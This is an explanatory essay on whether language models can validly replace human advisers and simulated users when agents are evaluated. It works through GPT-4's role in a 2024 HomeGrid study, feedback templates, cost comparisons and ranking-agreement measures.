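# Language models in place of human advisers when agents are evaluated

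## Human advice to agents and what a valid replacement must do

Some computer programs, called agents, work through a task one action at a time in a physical or simulated environment and take advice in ordinary language along the way. For example, somebody might tell a household robot that the cup is in the other cupboard, or a coding assistant might read a programmer's comment on its last attempt. Researchers want to know how well agents use advice. The direct way to find out is to have people give it, but that is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use a large language model instead (a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that produces text after training on very large amounts of it) and report the agent's score much as if a person had been helping. Whether the score holds for human advisers depends on how the model does their job and on what researchers want to conclude from the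 score.

### An agent, its task and the advice it gets

HomeGrid, a small simulated house laid out as a grid, is a simple example. *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) used it as one of four environments in a study that also put GPT-4 in the adviser's place. Suppose the task is to open the recycling bin. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and picks one action. It can move in one of four directions, pick up or drop an object, or try to open a bin by pressing its pedal, lifting it or grasping it. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the bin is open or time runs out. The environment also returns a number, called the reward. The agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0.5 for completing a subgoal, so most steps earn nothing.

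The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Xi and colleagues write it as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of taking action aₜ at step t given the history hₜ of everything the agent has observed, done and been told so far, and the rewards it has received. The agent aims to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 at step 10 and about 0.12 at step 20, so the agent does better if it reaches the bin sooner.

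The language feedback an agent has "heard" consists of comments or suggestions in ordinary language that reach it while it works. In *LLF-Bench*, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) explain why a sentence can be more useful than a reward. A reward reduces everything a teacher might want to convey to one number, which arrives only after the agent has acted. A sentence can explain what was wrong with the action or name a better one. Cheng and colleagues treat the reward as a special case of language feedback, in which the teacher says only "You've received a reward of X."

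Hindsight feedback comments on what the agent has just done, and foresight feedback suggests what it should do next. If the agent walks away from the bin, "that was the wrong direction" is hindsight and "turn round and go left" is foresight. The two differ in how many options they leave the agent. If it has reached the bin and tried to lift it, "lifting was wrong" leaves two other ways of opening the bin, while "press the pedal" tells it which one works. An adviser can also put both kinds into one message, which Xi and colleagues count as the most informative feedback. Cheng and colleagues divide hindsight feedback further, separating a bare verdict on the agent's current performance from an explanation of what was wrong with its earlier behavior.

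### Adviser, user and judge

The person who says "press the pedal" is an adviser, who steers the agent. People can also act as users or judges when researchers evaluate agents. A user has the goal and the information that goes with it, such as whether the bottle should be recycled, or which flight to change and how much the new one may cost. A judge rates the result.

An adviser and a user may both talk to the agent throughout an episode, but the adviser knows something about how to do the task, while the user knows what the task is. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated and real users in math tutoring and document writing. It treats a test as meaningful only if the user has information the assistant lacks. Otherwise the assistant could finish the job without talking to anybody. It also uses separate components for the user and the rater, each with its own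 instructions.

A person trying out a customer-service agent states the problem, corrects the agent when it goes wrong and says afterwards whether it helped. A language model that replaces this person takes over several jobs, and can do one well and another badly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people deal with a customer-service agent and then fill in a survey about it. GPT-5.1 answered the same survey about the same conversations. It rated the agent much more human-like than the people had, but gave it slightly lower ratings than they did for completing the task.

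The language models considered here replace the human adviser or user. The judge is relevant only when a simulated user also rates the agent, because errors in the conversation and errors in the rating then affect the same score. In many tests, a program judges the agent. HomeGrid, for example, gives its reward when the bin opens, regardless of who gave the advice.

### Why researchers replace people

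Simulated advisers stood in for people in tests of agents before language models were used to give advice. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes simulated trainers that replace humans so that tests are quick and repeatable. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes simulated advisers as useful for saving time early in a project, but notes that results with them can differ from results with people because they do not behave like people. The survey calls for more studies of this difference.

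The best-known cost figures come from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who built MINT, a benchmark in which language models solve problems over several turns. Two people wrote feedback for it, taking an average of 96 seconds per turn. At that rate, a hundred turns take 2 hours and 40 minutes and cost about $90 at $33.82 an hour, the average US private-sector wage outside farming in August 2023. Running one model through the benchmark with GPT-4 as the adviser cost around $100, which Wang and colleagues put at roughly 7% of the cost of hiring people. These 2023 estimates depend on the speed of two annotators, an economy-wide wage that may be wrong for the people one would hire, and OpenAI's price for GPT-4 at the time.

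The cost ratio matters more than it would in a test with fixed questions, because advice responds to what a particular agent has just done and cannot be reused for the next one. The 7% figure implies that human advice would cost about $1,400 per model, or about $28,000 for the twenty models in MINT, compared with $2,000 for advice from GPT-4.

The cost gap is wider for whole conversations. Dou and colleagues report that a math-tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a real person and $0.09 with their best simulated users, while a document-writing conversation cost $6.50 and $0.10 respectively. The human conversations lasted more than twenty minutes each. Collecting all 909 cost around $10,000, or about $11 each, so the $5.33 and $6.50 figures probably leave out some of the cost.

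People are also hard to hold constant. Dou and colleagues found that when two participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they rated the interaction differently in 78.5% of pairs. In math tutoring, when two people took the same problem to the same assistant, only one reached the right answer in 35.3% of pairs. A researcher who tests one agent in spring and another in autumn, with different participants, cannot easily tell whether a difference in results comes from the agents or the participants. Simulated users make experiments reproducible because they can be controlled, according to *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025).

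A reproducible result can still be wrong, though. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) reports a test in a cooking simulator that kept the assistant and the 90 episodes fixed and changed only the language model playing the user. With Qwen3.8-27B as the user, 2 episodes (2.2%) ended in success before the deadline, compared with 26 (28.9%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another laboratory could presumably reproduce either figure by using the same model, but at most one can match what people would have produced.

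### Three tests of a replacement

A valid replacement, then, has to match people in some respect, and there are three respects that researchers regularly have in mind.

One requirement is that the model should behave as people do in the same situation. It should give the same kinds of advice about as often, in similar words, and stay silent when they would. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) expresses this as the similarity between the simulated user's policy and the real user's. Nobody can observe a person's policy directly, so in practice evaluators compare the conversations that the two policies produce.

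Another requirement is that the agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes, should be the same with the model as with people. Bernard and Balog allow a tolerance, ε, requiring that |M(people) − M(model)| ≤ ε, where M is the agent's measured performance. How large ε may be depends on the use. An average can also hide errors that cancel, so *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares success rates separately at each level of task difficulty and averages the absolute differences, a measure called calibration error. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones with people, but 50% of each with a model. If there are equally many easy and hard tasks, both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 30 percentage points.

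The remaining test is whether agents rank in the same order with the model as with people. With more than two agents, a common measure is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

Some invented numbers show how far level and ranking can come apart.

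| Source of the advice | Agent A | Agent B | Average | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 45% | B |
| Model X | 60% | 70% | 65% | B |
| Model Y | 50% | 40% | 45% | A |

Model X misses each agent's success rate by 20 points but ranks the agents correctly. Model Y gets the average success rate exactly right and misses each agent's rate by only 10 points, but it ranks the agents in the wrong order. A researcher who tolerated errors of up to 15 points would accept Y, reject X, and then pick the worse agent.

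A simulator can also rank agents correctly but get the gap between them badly wrong. In an example from Bernard and Balog, two agents score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users but 0.05 and 0.8 with a simulator, which widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.75.

None of these numbers measures behavior. Another model could reproduce 40% and 50% exactly while giving advice that no person would give, for example by staying silent half the time and being twice as informative as people when it speaks. Similar behavior doesn't guarantee a similar success rate either. Bernard and Balog built five simulated user populations from five sets of real dialogues, took each in turn as the reference, and ranked the other four by similarity of behavior and by closeness in success rate. With two measures of similarity, this gave ten comparisons of rankings, and τ was negative in six of them. In one case, the population whose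 turn-by-turn behavior was closest to the reference missed its success rate by 68.5 points, while the population with the least similar behavior matched it exactly. The success labels came from a formula whose weights Bernard and Balog call somewhat arbitrary. The formula makes some populations harder to please than others, and this difference doesn't show in the sequence of their actions. The experiment therefore can't establish how often the tests disagree among real people, but it does show that passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another.

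More recent evidence from real sessions points the same way. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares six simulated users with 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and designs. It measures agreement with a reference ranking of nine agents, similarity to real users as a population, and faithfulness to the individual user whose session the simulator was replaying. No simulator led on all three measures. The one from *SimulatorArena* ranked the agents best, with a τ of 0.67. One built on the model Sonnet 5 was closest to real users as a population, but its ranking had a τ of only 0.44. Nine agents make 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the two simulators put about 30 and 26 pairs in the right order, which is a small difference. The reference ranking also has a weakness, because it came from a language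 model's labels of how satisfied real users seemed, and the same model labeled the simulated users' reactions.

### What the claim requires

The test a replacement must pass depends on what the researcher claims about the agent. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general failure, in which data gathered for one purpose are used as evidence for a different claim. The conclusion can then be unsupported even if the measurement is accurate.

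The claim "B is better than A" depends on the ranking, so it can hold even when the measured success rates are far off. If the agents have success rates h_A and h_B with human advice, with B ahead, and using a model instead shifts those rates by d_A and d_B, the order holds as long as d_A − d_B is smaller than h_B − h_A. Model X shifts both agents by 20 points, so B keeps its lead. Model Y raises A by 10 points and lowers B by 10, which reverses the order because B led by only 10 points with human advice. An error shared equally by all the agents therefore doesn't affect the ranking, but an error that favors one of them can change it, especially when the agents are close.

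The shifts can be unequal. If A needs complete instructions and B copes with vague ones by asking a question, an adviser that always gives complete instructions helps A and makes B's skill unnecessary. If the instructions are good enough, both agents open every bin and the test cannot separate them. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) ties the practical value of simulation for comparisons to how well it distinguishes between systems. Checking a ranking with any confidence also requires more than two agents, because random guessing puts two agents in the right order half the time.

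Agreement on how agents rank doesn't support a claim about how often one succeeds, such as "Agent A succeeds half the time." In the customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. A company that relied on the higher figure would expect the agent to fail in fewer than one case in four, but with people like those in the study it would fail in more than one in three. The participants were mostly English speakers in the United States playing a customer's part, and the results may not hold for other users, who may be less patient or less willing to correct the agent. The study also had three groups of people do the same tasks and found a calibration error of about 8 points between people, so it would be unreasonable to demand zero from a model.

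The claim "A understands people" places the strictest requirements on a replacement adviser. An agent can only show that it copes with vague, late or mistaken advice if some of the advice it gets is vague, late or mistaken in roughly the way that people's advice is. The replacement's behavior must therefore match that of human advisers, and the agent must also succeed with that advice. For example, a person in the kitchen might say "no, the other one", leaving the agent to work out whether that means the other bin or the other way of opening it. If a model adviser instead says "press the pedal on the recycling bin", the agent has nothing to work out, and its success shows only that it can follow clear instructions.

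## The experiment that put GPT-4 in the adviser's place

Xi and colleagues drew a conclusion of this strict kind in the autumn of 2024. They wrote that they had evaluated agents' "ability to understand real-world human language", with GPT-4 as a proxy for the humans. Their main question, though, was whether an agent learns more when the advice in its training data carries more information and is worded in more varied ways. GPT-4 reworded advice for the training data and also advised the trained agents during the test.

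### Four environments and their experts

HomeGrid is a simulated house with 38 tasks of five types, such as finding an object, moving one, or opening a bin. The locations of the objects and bins change between episodes, as does the way each bin opens, so an agent can't just memorize that the recycling bin has a pedal. The agent sees the house as an image.

ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and responds with commands, such as to take, clean or heat an object. The object may be in any of 50 places. In Messenger, the agent moves around a grid among several other characters. It has to fetch a message from one of them and deliver it to another without running into an enemy. A manual describes the characters' roles and movements, but the agent has to work out which character is which from how they move. In MetaWorld, a simulated robot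 arm must pick up a wrench and put it on a peg while random disturbances knock the arm off course.

Each environment also needs an expert policy, a program that gives the right action at every step. For HomeGrid, Xi and colleagues wrote a planner that searches for the shortest route to the target and then performs the correct action there. Their planner for Messenger weighs the distance to the target against the distance to the nearest enemy. For ALFWorld they used a ready-made planner from *LLF-Bench*, and for MetaWorld they adapted the benchmark's own controller so that it could recover from the disturbances. These experts have information that the agent lacks. The Messenger planner, for instance, is given the identity of the enemy, which the agent has to infer.

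### The agent and its training

The agents learned offline, from recorded episodes rather than by trying actions themselves. To make the recordings, Xi and colleagues ran the expert with 10–20% random noise, so that the data contained mistakes and recoveries from them. With noise above 50%, agents started to learn the mistakes.

At each step of a recording, a program compared the action taken with the expert's action and attached a sentence of advice. The sentence came either from a template (a fixed sentence, sometimes with slots to fill in) or from a paraphrase pool, a stored set of GPT-4's rewordings of each template. For example, GPT-4 reworded the template "Turn back" as "Make a 180-degree turn right now."

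The agent is a decision transformer, a neural network that treats an episode as a sequence and predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. An ordinary decision transformer takes three inputs for each step: the observation, the action, and the reward still to come. During a test, the researcher sets this reward to a high value so that the network produces the sort of action that led to high rewards in the recordings. Xi and colleagues added the feedback sentence as a fourth input. With a task description at the front and a memory of K steps, the network takes 4K + 1 items, or 41 in the three environments where K was 10. The combination wasn't entirely new, since *LLF-Bench* had supplied some of the advice and *Is Feedback All You Need?* (2023) had already modified a decision transformer to study automatically generated language feedback.

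A separate pretrained model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence of advice into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the network receives that list instead of the words. Xi and colleagues kept Sentence-BERT fixed, so all the agent learns about language is which actions tend to go with which lists. The networks are also small by current standards, at between 6.5 and 290 megabytes, and each trained within about five hours on a single graphics card.

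In each environment, five agents learned from recordings with different advice:

- no language at all
- hindsight feedback from templates
- foresight feedback from templates
- both kinds from templates
- both kinds in GPT-4's rewordings

The amount of data varied a lot between environments, from 100 recorded episodes in HomeGrid to 20,000 in Messenger.

### One step of the test

Xi and colleagues illustrate the process with the task of opening the recycling bin. The agent has reached the bin, and the expert's action is to press the pedal, but the agent moves up. Because the two actions differ, the environment produces the hindsight template "You have gone to the wrong direction." The expert then chooses to move down from the agent's new position, and the environment turns this action into the foresight template "Turn back."

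In the training recordings, the agent received these sentences or rewordings of them directly, but in the test they went to GPT-4 first. Its prompt contained both sentences, the true state of the environment, and the history of states and actions. GPT-4 then decided what Xi and colleagues call "whether to speak", "what to speak" and "how to speak". It could rephrase, combine, shorten or discard the sentences. The agent received whatever GPT-4 wrote, or an empty string if GPT-4 chose not to speak.

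Suppose the agent now moves down, as the expert would. The next pair of templates is "You are doing well so far" and "Pedal to open the recycling bin", and GPT-4 decides again.

The expert had already worked out what the agent should do, so GPT-4's job was closer to an editor's than a teacher's. The agent couldn't reply or ask what a sentence meant.

It is somewhat unclear which model did the editing. Xi and colleagues name only GPT-4 in one version of the paper, but in the conference proceedings they write "GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4" without specifying which advised in which test. GPT-3.5-turbo was the weaker model, so some scores may come from a less capable adviser than the usual description of the experiment suggests.

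The paper prints three examples of what the model did with its freedom.

| Hindsight text in the prompt | Foresight text in the prompt | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| "Your efforts up to now haven't gone unnoticed." | "The fruit is in the kitchen area." | "Good effort, but the fruit is in the kitchen area." |
| "You seem to be veering off the right track." | "Could you swivel to face the opposite way?" | "You should turn around and face the opposite way." |
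| "So far, you're showing a lot of promise." | "Check the living room for the plates." | Nothing |

In the first example, the model merged the two sentences. In the second, it dropped the criticism and kept the instruction, and in the third it gave no feedback. Xi and colleagues say this was because the model thought the agent didn't need help. That may be right, but the discarded text included where to look for the plates, and the example doesn't show whether the agent already knew. The texts in the prompt also look like rewordings from the paraphrase pool rather than the original templates. If so, the model was editing sentences that GPT-4 had already rewritten once.

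The three chosen examples show that each behavior occurred, but not how common it was. Xi and colleagues don't report how often the adviser merged, dropped or withheld advice across the thousands of episodes in the test.

Alongside these examples, Xi and colleagues say that the set-up could extend to multi-turn dialogue in which people and machines work on a task together. They cite earlier work on dialogue systems but did not test the idea. It would be a large extension, since the agent would have to produce language as well as read it, and the adviser would have to respond to the agent.

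### What the scores show

Each agent completed five runs of 100 random seeds, where each seed sets an episode's starting position and layout. The tasks were the same types as in training, but with new layouts.

| Advice in the training data | Mean reward in HomeGrid | Average over the four environments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.212 | 37.95% |
| Hindsight, templates | 0.246 | not given |
| Foresight, templates | 0.262 | not given |
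| Both, templates | 0.285 | 47.81% |
| Both, reworded by GPT-4 | 0.442 | 57.95% |

Training on both kinds of feedback in fixed wording added 9.86 points to the average, and varying the wording added another 10.14. In HomeGrid, the gain from varying the wording was about twice the gain from adding the feedback.

The percentages are average rewards, so the best agent's 57.95% does not measure the share of tasks it completed. Xi and colleagues gave extra reward for reaching subgoals in HomeGrid and ALFWorld. On a HomeGrid task with a subgoal, an agent that always reached the subgoal but never finished the task would score 50%.

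The agent in the first row never saw advice in training, but GPT-4 advised it during the test like all the others, so its score isn't what an agent achieves on its own. In HomeGrid, the same agent scored slightly higher without advice, at 0.235, presumably because it had never learned how to use it.

The experiment compares five ways of training an agent, all tested with one adviser, whose habits can affect which way performs best. In Messenger, for example, the agent trained without language did surprisingly well against the agents trained on only one kind of template. Xi and colleagues' explanation is that agents trained only on fixed sentences couldn't extract the information from GPT-4's mixed and varied ones. When they instead trained agents on one kind of feedback reworded by GPT-4, these agents beat the one trained without language. An adviser who spoke in short fixed phrases, as some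 people might when directing a robot, could have produced a different ranking.

A second experiment tested how well agents pick up a new task. Xi and colleagues trained agents as before, then gave them 5, 10 or 20 recorded episodes of a task they hadn't seen. In Messenger, for example, the agent now had to reach the goal before finding the message. GPT-4 was again the adviser. After 20 episodes, the agent with no language in its original training scored 0.270, while agents trained with hindsight, foresight or both scored 0.378, 0.464 and 0.608 respectively. All the training advice was in GPT-4's wording, so differences in variety of wording can't explain the gaps. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the first that the content of the advice matters, at least when GPT-4 gives it.

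### The untested assumption about people

No person advised an agent in the study. Xi and colleagues say that the feedback should ideally come from real people, and that they used GPT-4 because of the cost. They describe GPT-4's output as "mimicking a real human", but the experiment doesn't test this description. Without human sessions, GPT-4's behavior can't be compared with a human adviser's, and there is no human-advised score to compare with 57.95% or human-advised ranking of the five agents.

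The design is based on the reasonable idea that people, unlike templates, vary in how often they speak, how much they say and how they phrase it, so GPT-4 was allowed to decide all three. But its choices wouldn't necessarily match a person's. If people spoke at one step in ten and GPT-4 at eight in ten, the agent would get help eight times as often from GPT-4. That difference would matter because, in a separate test, agents earned more reward the more often they received feedback.

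Xi and colleagues made the same assumption in the second experiment. They gave every agent varied advice of both kinds while it learned the new task, reasoning that humans would likely provide this. They may be right, but a tired or hurried person might also say "no, left" repeatedly.

Xi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's language may not cover all human styles and might miss idioms, dialects and cultural references. They also note that the environments are mostly games without real-life images. The language caveat concerns only how the adviser speaks. It doesn't cover what a human adviser would know, which is probably less than a planner with access to the true state knows, or when a human would bother to speak.

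The labor required explains why people didn't advise the agents throughout the experiment, but it's a weaker reason for having no human check at all. Five agents in four environments with 500 episodes each make 10,000 episodes. If each episode lasted ten steps and a person needed ten seconds per step, the advice would take about 280 hours. On the same assumptions, comparing two agents in HomeGrid over 100 episodes each would take less than six hours. That would have been enough to check roughly whether the gap between 0.285 and 0.442 also appears with human advice.

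### What later researchers did with the design

Both the adviser and the agents in this experiment are now well behind the state of the art, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. The design still matters because researchers continue to use model feedback in similar ways. No published follow-up appears to have repeated the test with human advisers.

The closest successor, *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025), trained agents on recordings with mistakes and feedback in a grid world, but generated all the feedback with rules instead of a language model. This avoided inconsistencies that would have made it harder to tell what the agents were learning from. The agents saw only images, which were available in just one of the four environments in the 2024 study. On unseen combinations of color and shape, agents trained with language feedback succeeded in 68.0% of episodes, compared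 with 16.9% for agents trained on optimal examples without feedback. When McCallum and colleagues replaced the feedback with random English sentences at random steps, or removed it, the performance of agents trained on language feedback alone collapsed. Xi and colleagues had found their agents much less sensitive to missing or misleading advice. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain this contrast, but an agent as dependent on feedback as those in *FOSSIL* could score very differently with an adviser who is often silent or irrelevant.

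Werner, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, came closer to a comparison with people. They had a language model write a program that acted as the teacher while a robot learned a task. If the robot's intended movement pointed in nearly the same direction as the program's, the teacher approved it. Otherwise, the teacher replaced it with the program's movement. Werner and colleagues report success rates equal to or better than those of CEILing, an earlier method with a human teacher. This is evidence that a model can replace a person as a source of corrections in training. It tells us little about whether an agent can understand human advice, because the teacher never gave the robot a sentence to interpret.

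By 2026, stronger models were acting as advisers. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), the model Opus 4.7 Max wrote "simulated human feedback" on an agent's failed attempts during training. Its instructions were to act like an experienced human coach rather than an oracle, but it also saw the result of the program that checked the agent's work. As in the 2024 study, the model resembled a human adviser because it was instructed to. The agent received no feedback in the final test, so feedback could affect its score there only through what it had learned in training.

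*RoboThink* (2026) shows more clearly how much the choice of adviser matters, because it doesn't claim that its advisers resemble people. Ten current models each gave feedback to the same robot policy on simulated tasks in which the robot's movements drifted away from its commands. The policy succeeded in 76% to 91% of episodes, depending on the adviser, and its success rate rose almost linearly with the adviser's accuracy (correlation 0.96). If the same holds for human advisers, a model that is more accurate than people will make an agent look better than it would be with human advisers. Feedback also made the robot perform worse if it hadn't first trained on such feedback, much like the HomeGrid agent that did better without GPT-4's advice.

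*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses 4,000 recorded conversations between people and AI assistants to test whether a simulated user criticizes the assistant at about the same times as the real user did. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labels each simulated reaction as criticism or not, which introduces errors into the measurement. Researchers could run the same test on GPT-4's decisions about whether to speak in HomeGrid, but they would first need recordings of people advising the agent.

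## Templates: where the content of the advice comes from

A person advising a household robot has to look at the scene, work out what the robot should do and put it into words. In HomeGrid, a planner and a set of templates did all of this, and GPT-4 then edited the result.

### From an expert's action to a sentence

One template is "Pedal to open the recycling bin." The HomeGrid planner, as Xi and colleagues describe it, splits this task into getting to the bin and opening it. It finds a shortest route with breadth-first search, which checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. Once the agent is at the bin, the planner returns the one action that opens it in this episode, and the environment turns that action into the sentence. The planner never has to guess the action, but a person looking at the screen might, unless they spotted a pedal.

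ALFWorld's templates have slots, as in "You made a mistake by taking the bad action {action}." The ready-made planner has an optimal sequence of commands for the episode. If the next command in that sequence is "open drawer 1" and the agent opens drawer 2 instead, the program puts "open drawer 2" into the slot. It then fills a foresight template, "You should now take the {action} action", with the planner's next command.

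A "mistake" here is a departure from one particular plan, and such a departure isn't always an error. If the target is two squares up and two squares to the right, there are six shortest routes, and the agent may take a different one from the planner. HomeGrid's rules also take distance into account, which should prevent some false alarms. Planners can also miss the best route. In *FOSSIL*, McCallum and colleagues found that their agents' most efficient successful episodes took about 70% as many steps as the planner's solution.

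### Many sentences, few meanings

Xi and colleagues used 53 templates in the four environments, some taken from earlier work. GPT-4 reworded each template between 70 and 200 times.

| Environment | Hindsight templates | Foresight templates | Rewordings per template | Rewordings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | 20 | 9 | 70 | 2,030 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 4 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Messenger | 4 | 4 | 80 | 640 |
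| MetaWorld | 2 | 6 | 180 | 1,440 |

Rewording the templates produces more sentences without adding meanings. In HomeGrid, 20 hindsight and 9 foresight templates make at most 180 pairs. With 70 wordings for each half, every pair has 4,900 versions, so an agent could receive 882,000 different two-part messages built from those 180 pairs. Slots do add meanings, because "take the {action} action" can refer to any command in the game, but the rewordings have the same slots. There can even be fewer meanings than templates. Two of ALFWorld's four foresight templates, "You should now take the {action} action" and "Take {action} in the next step", mean the same thing.

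The templates also limit what an adviser can express. The examples that Xi and colleagues print never have the adviser offer alternatives, such as "try the kitchen, or else the living room", or admit to not knowing. One of GPT-4's rewordings for MetaWorld is "I think the hammer should be raised now." People often say "I think" to signal that they could be wrong, but this sentence comes from a controller with access to every object's location, so an agent trained on it has no reason to treat "I think" as a warning. A persona prompt that tells a model to sound hesitant would have the same problem if the model were still given perfect information.

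McCallum and colleagues provide some evidence that the rule behind the feedback matters more than the sentence expressing it. They used the same rules to generate either language feedback or numerical rewards, at about the same frequency. On unseen combinations of color and shape, agents trained with rewards succeeded in 69.6% of episodes, compared with 68.0% for agents trained with language feedback. The sentences included a reason for each verdict, but they gave the agents no clear advantage over numerical rewards. A different kind of agent, such as a large pretrained language model, might have made better use of the reasons.

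### The teacher in LLF-Bench

The ALFWorld templates come from *LLF-Bench*, which has a more detailed scheme than hindsight and foresight. Its teacher can give five types of feedback. In one of its environments, an agent goes from room to room in search of treasure, and the types might sound like this:

| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Current performance | "You haven't reached the treasure." |
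| Hindsight positive | "Going north was right, because it brought you closer." |
| Hindsight negative | "Going north was a mistake, because it took you further away." |
| Future positive | "Take the east door next." |
| Future negative | "Don't take the west door next." |

A researcher can choose any subset of these types, have the program pick a random subset at each step, or turn feedback off. By default, the agent gets every type that the environment supports. In six of the eight sets of problems, it gets all five, so it regularly receives a suggestion about what to do next, which makes the hints about what to avoid largely redundant. The random setting is harder because the agent sometimes has to manage without a suggestion. It still isn't much like advice from a person, who would choose between criticism and instruction based on what had just happened.

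Each type has about 4 to 20 wordings, to keep agents from overfitting to one phrasing. Cheng and colleagues describe the wordings as manually curated, though they thank ChatGPT and GPT-4 for some of them. MINT has a language model write the feedback during the test. Cheng and colleagues chose not to do this because it costs more, makes results more variable and doesn't easily capture the range of human feedback styles. Templates have at least as much trouble capturing that range.

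### How much information a sentence carries

Information theory gives a way to compare how much information "that was wrong" and "press the pedal" carry. If a message narrows n equally likely options to k, it carries log₂(n/k) bits, so each bit halves the number of options. With four possible actions, naming the right one leaves one option and carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while "that was wrong" leaves three and carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. With only two actions, either message leaves one option and carries 1 bit.

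| Equally likely options | "That was wrong" | Naming the right option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| 50 | 0.03 bits | 5.64 bits |

The last row roughly describes the search for an object in ALFWorld, where the object could be in 50 places. Telling the agent where the object is gives it nearly 200 times as much information as telling it that one place was wrong.

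Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, measured a gap of this kind in the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their agent had to find the colors of three hidden positions by testing guesses about one position at a time. With 3 possible colors, it needed an average of 9 tests if the feedback only showed whether a guess was contradicted, and 4 if the feedback also identified colors that were right. With 20 colors, it needed 51 and 18 tests respectively. Its success rate fell from 100% to 74% with the poorer feedback but stayed at 99% or above with the richer feedback.

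Xi and colleagues ran a small study in HomeGrid that partly fits this arithmetic. They used the expert to bring two agents to the same state, one trained without language and one trained on hindsight templates. They then forced a mistake and compared the agents' performance over 500 runs, treating the expert's actions as correct.

| Forced mistake | Trained without language | Trained on hindsight templates |
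|---|---|---|
| Moving the opposite way | 37.6% | 46.2% |
| Picking up instead of dropping, or the reverse | 37.4% | 41.8% |
| Opening a bin the wrong way | 23.5% | 24.8% |

Hindsight helped most with navigation and hardly at all with bins. The 1.3-point gain for bins is about as large as the reported margins of error (1.2 and 0.9 points), so it may not be real. Xi and colleagues' explanation is that if turning left was wrong, turning right must be correct, whereas a failed attempt on a bin leaves two other possibilities.

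However, HomeGrid has four directions, so telling an agent that its move was wrong would normally leave three possibilities. Here it left only one, because the researchers always forced the exact opposite of the expert's move. They had also made some of the errors in the HomeGrid training recordings by reversing the expert's next step, so an agent could learn that "wrong direction" means "go back". An agent's own mistakes needn't be reversals, and hindsight would probably help less with the ones that aren't.

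The agents also scored much lower than the arithmetic predicts. An agent that made full use of the sentence would nearly always recover from a reversal, and would open the bin about half the time by choosing between the two remaining methods. The agent trained on hindsight recovered 46.2% of the time and opened the bin 24.8% of the time. Most of the information in the advice therefore went unused, and better advice alone wouldn't have fixed that. The two agents also had different training, so we can't tell from the gains how much came from the sentence itself and how much from what the agent had learned earlier.

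### Changing the feedback can change the winner

More informative feedback doesn't help all agents equally. Li and colleagues tested this in a version of Twenty Questions, where the agent must identify one of 432 entities described by five attributes. The ordinary feedback, such as "the target is not a mammal", comes from templates. In another condition the agent got only a binary verdict, and in a third the feedback named the requirement the guess had violated. They tested three ways of prompting the same language model, Qwen3-4B, over 100 games in each condition. Direct prompting shows the model the game's history. Reflexion also has it write notes on failed attempts, and Self-Refine has it criticize and revise its own answers.

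| Method | Ordinary text | Verdict only | Requirement named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 12% | 43% | 100% |
| Reflexion | 11% | 29% | 100% |
| Self-Refine | 73% | 19% | 100% |

Self-Refine beats direct prompting by 61 points when the feedback is ordinary text and loses by 24 points when it is a bare verdict. Both gaps are far too large to be chance. When the feedback names the requirement, all three methods score perfectly, so the test can't separate them. The choice of template style therefore partly determines which agent wins, even if the advice is correct in every style. These results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model, and a stronger one might depend less on the form of the feedback.

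*LUMINA* (2026) also finds unequal benefits when language-model agents get help from an oracle, a program that can estimate the best actions at any turn. The help generally improved their results, but how much depended on the environment and the model's size. If a small agent gains more from perfect help than a large one, a test with a perfect adviser will understate the difference between them.

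Some findings hold when the adviser changes. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested four models that had to ask for missing information from programs that answered cooperatively, at random or adversarially. All four models scored highest with cooperative answers. But allowing more turns still tended to help when the answers changed, with 54 of 64 fitted trends pointing upward, so the conclusion that extra turns help seems fairly safe.

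### Advice that is always right

Templates filled in by an expert are almost always correct and relevant to the current step, and they draw on the hidden state of the environment. Human advisers make mistakes, guess, and see only part of the scene.

Even occasional errors greatly reduce the value of advice. Suppose an adviser names one of four equally likely actions and is right 80% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. Each piece of advice then carries about 0.96 bits of information on average, less than half of the 2 bits from a perfect adviser. The agent also has to learn when to trust the advice, which it never has to do with a planner.

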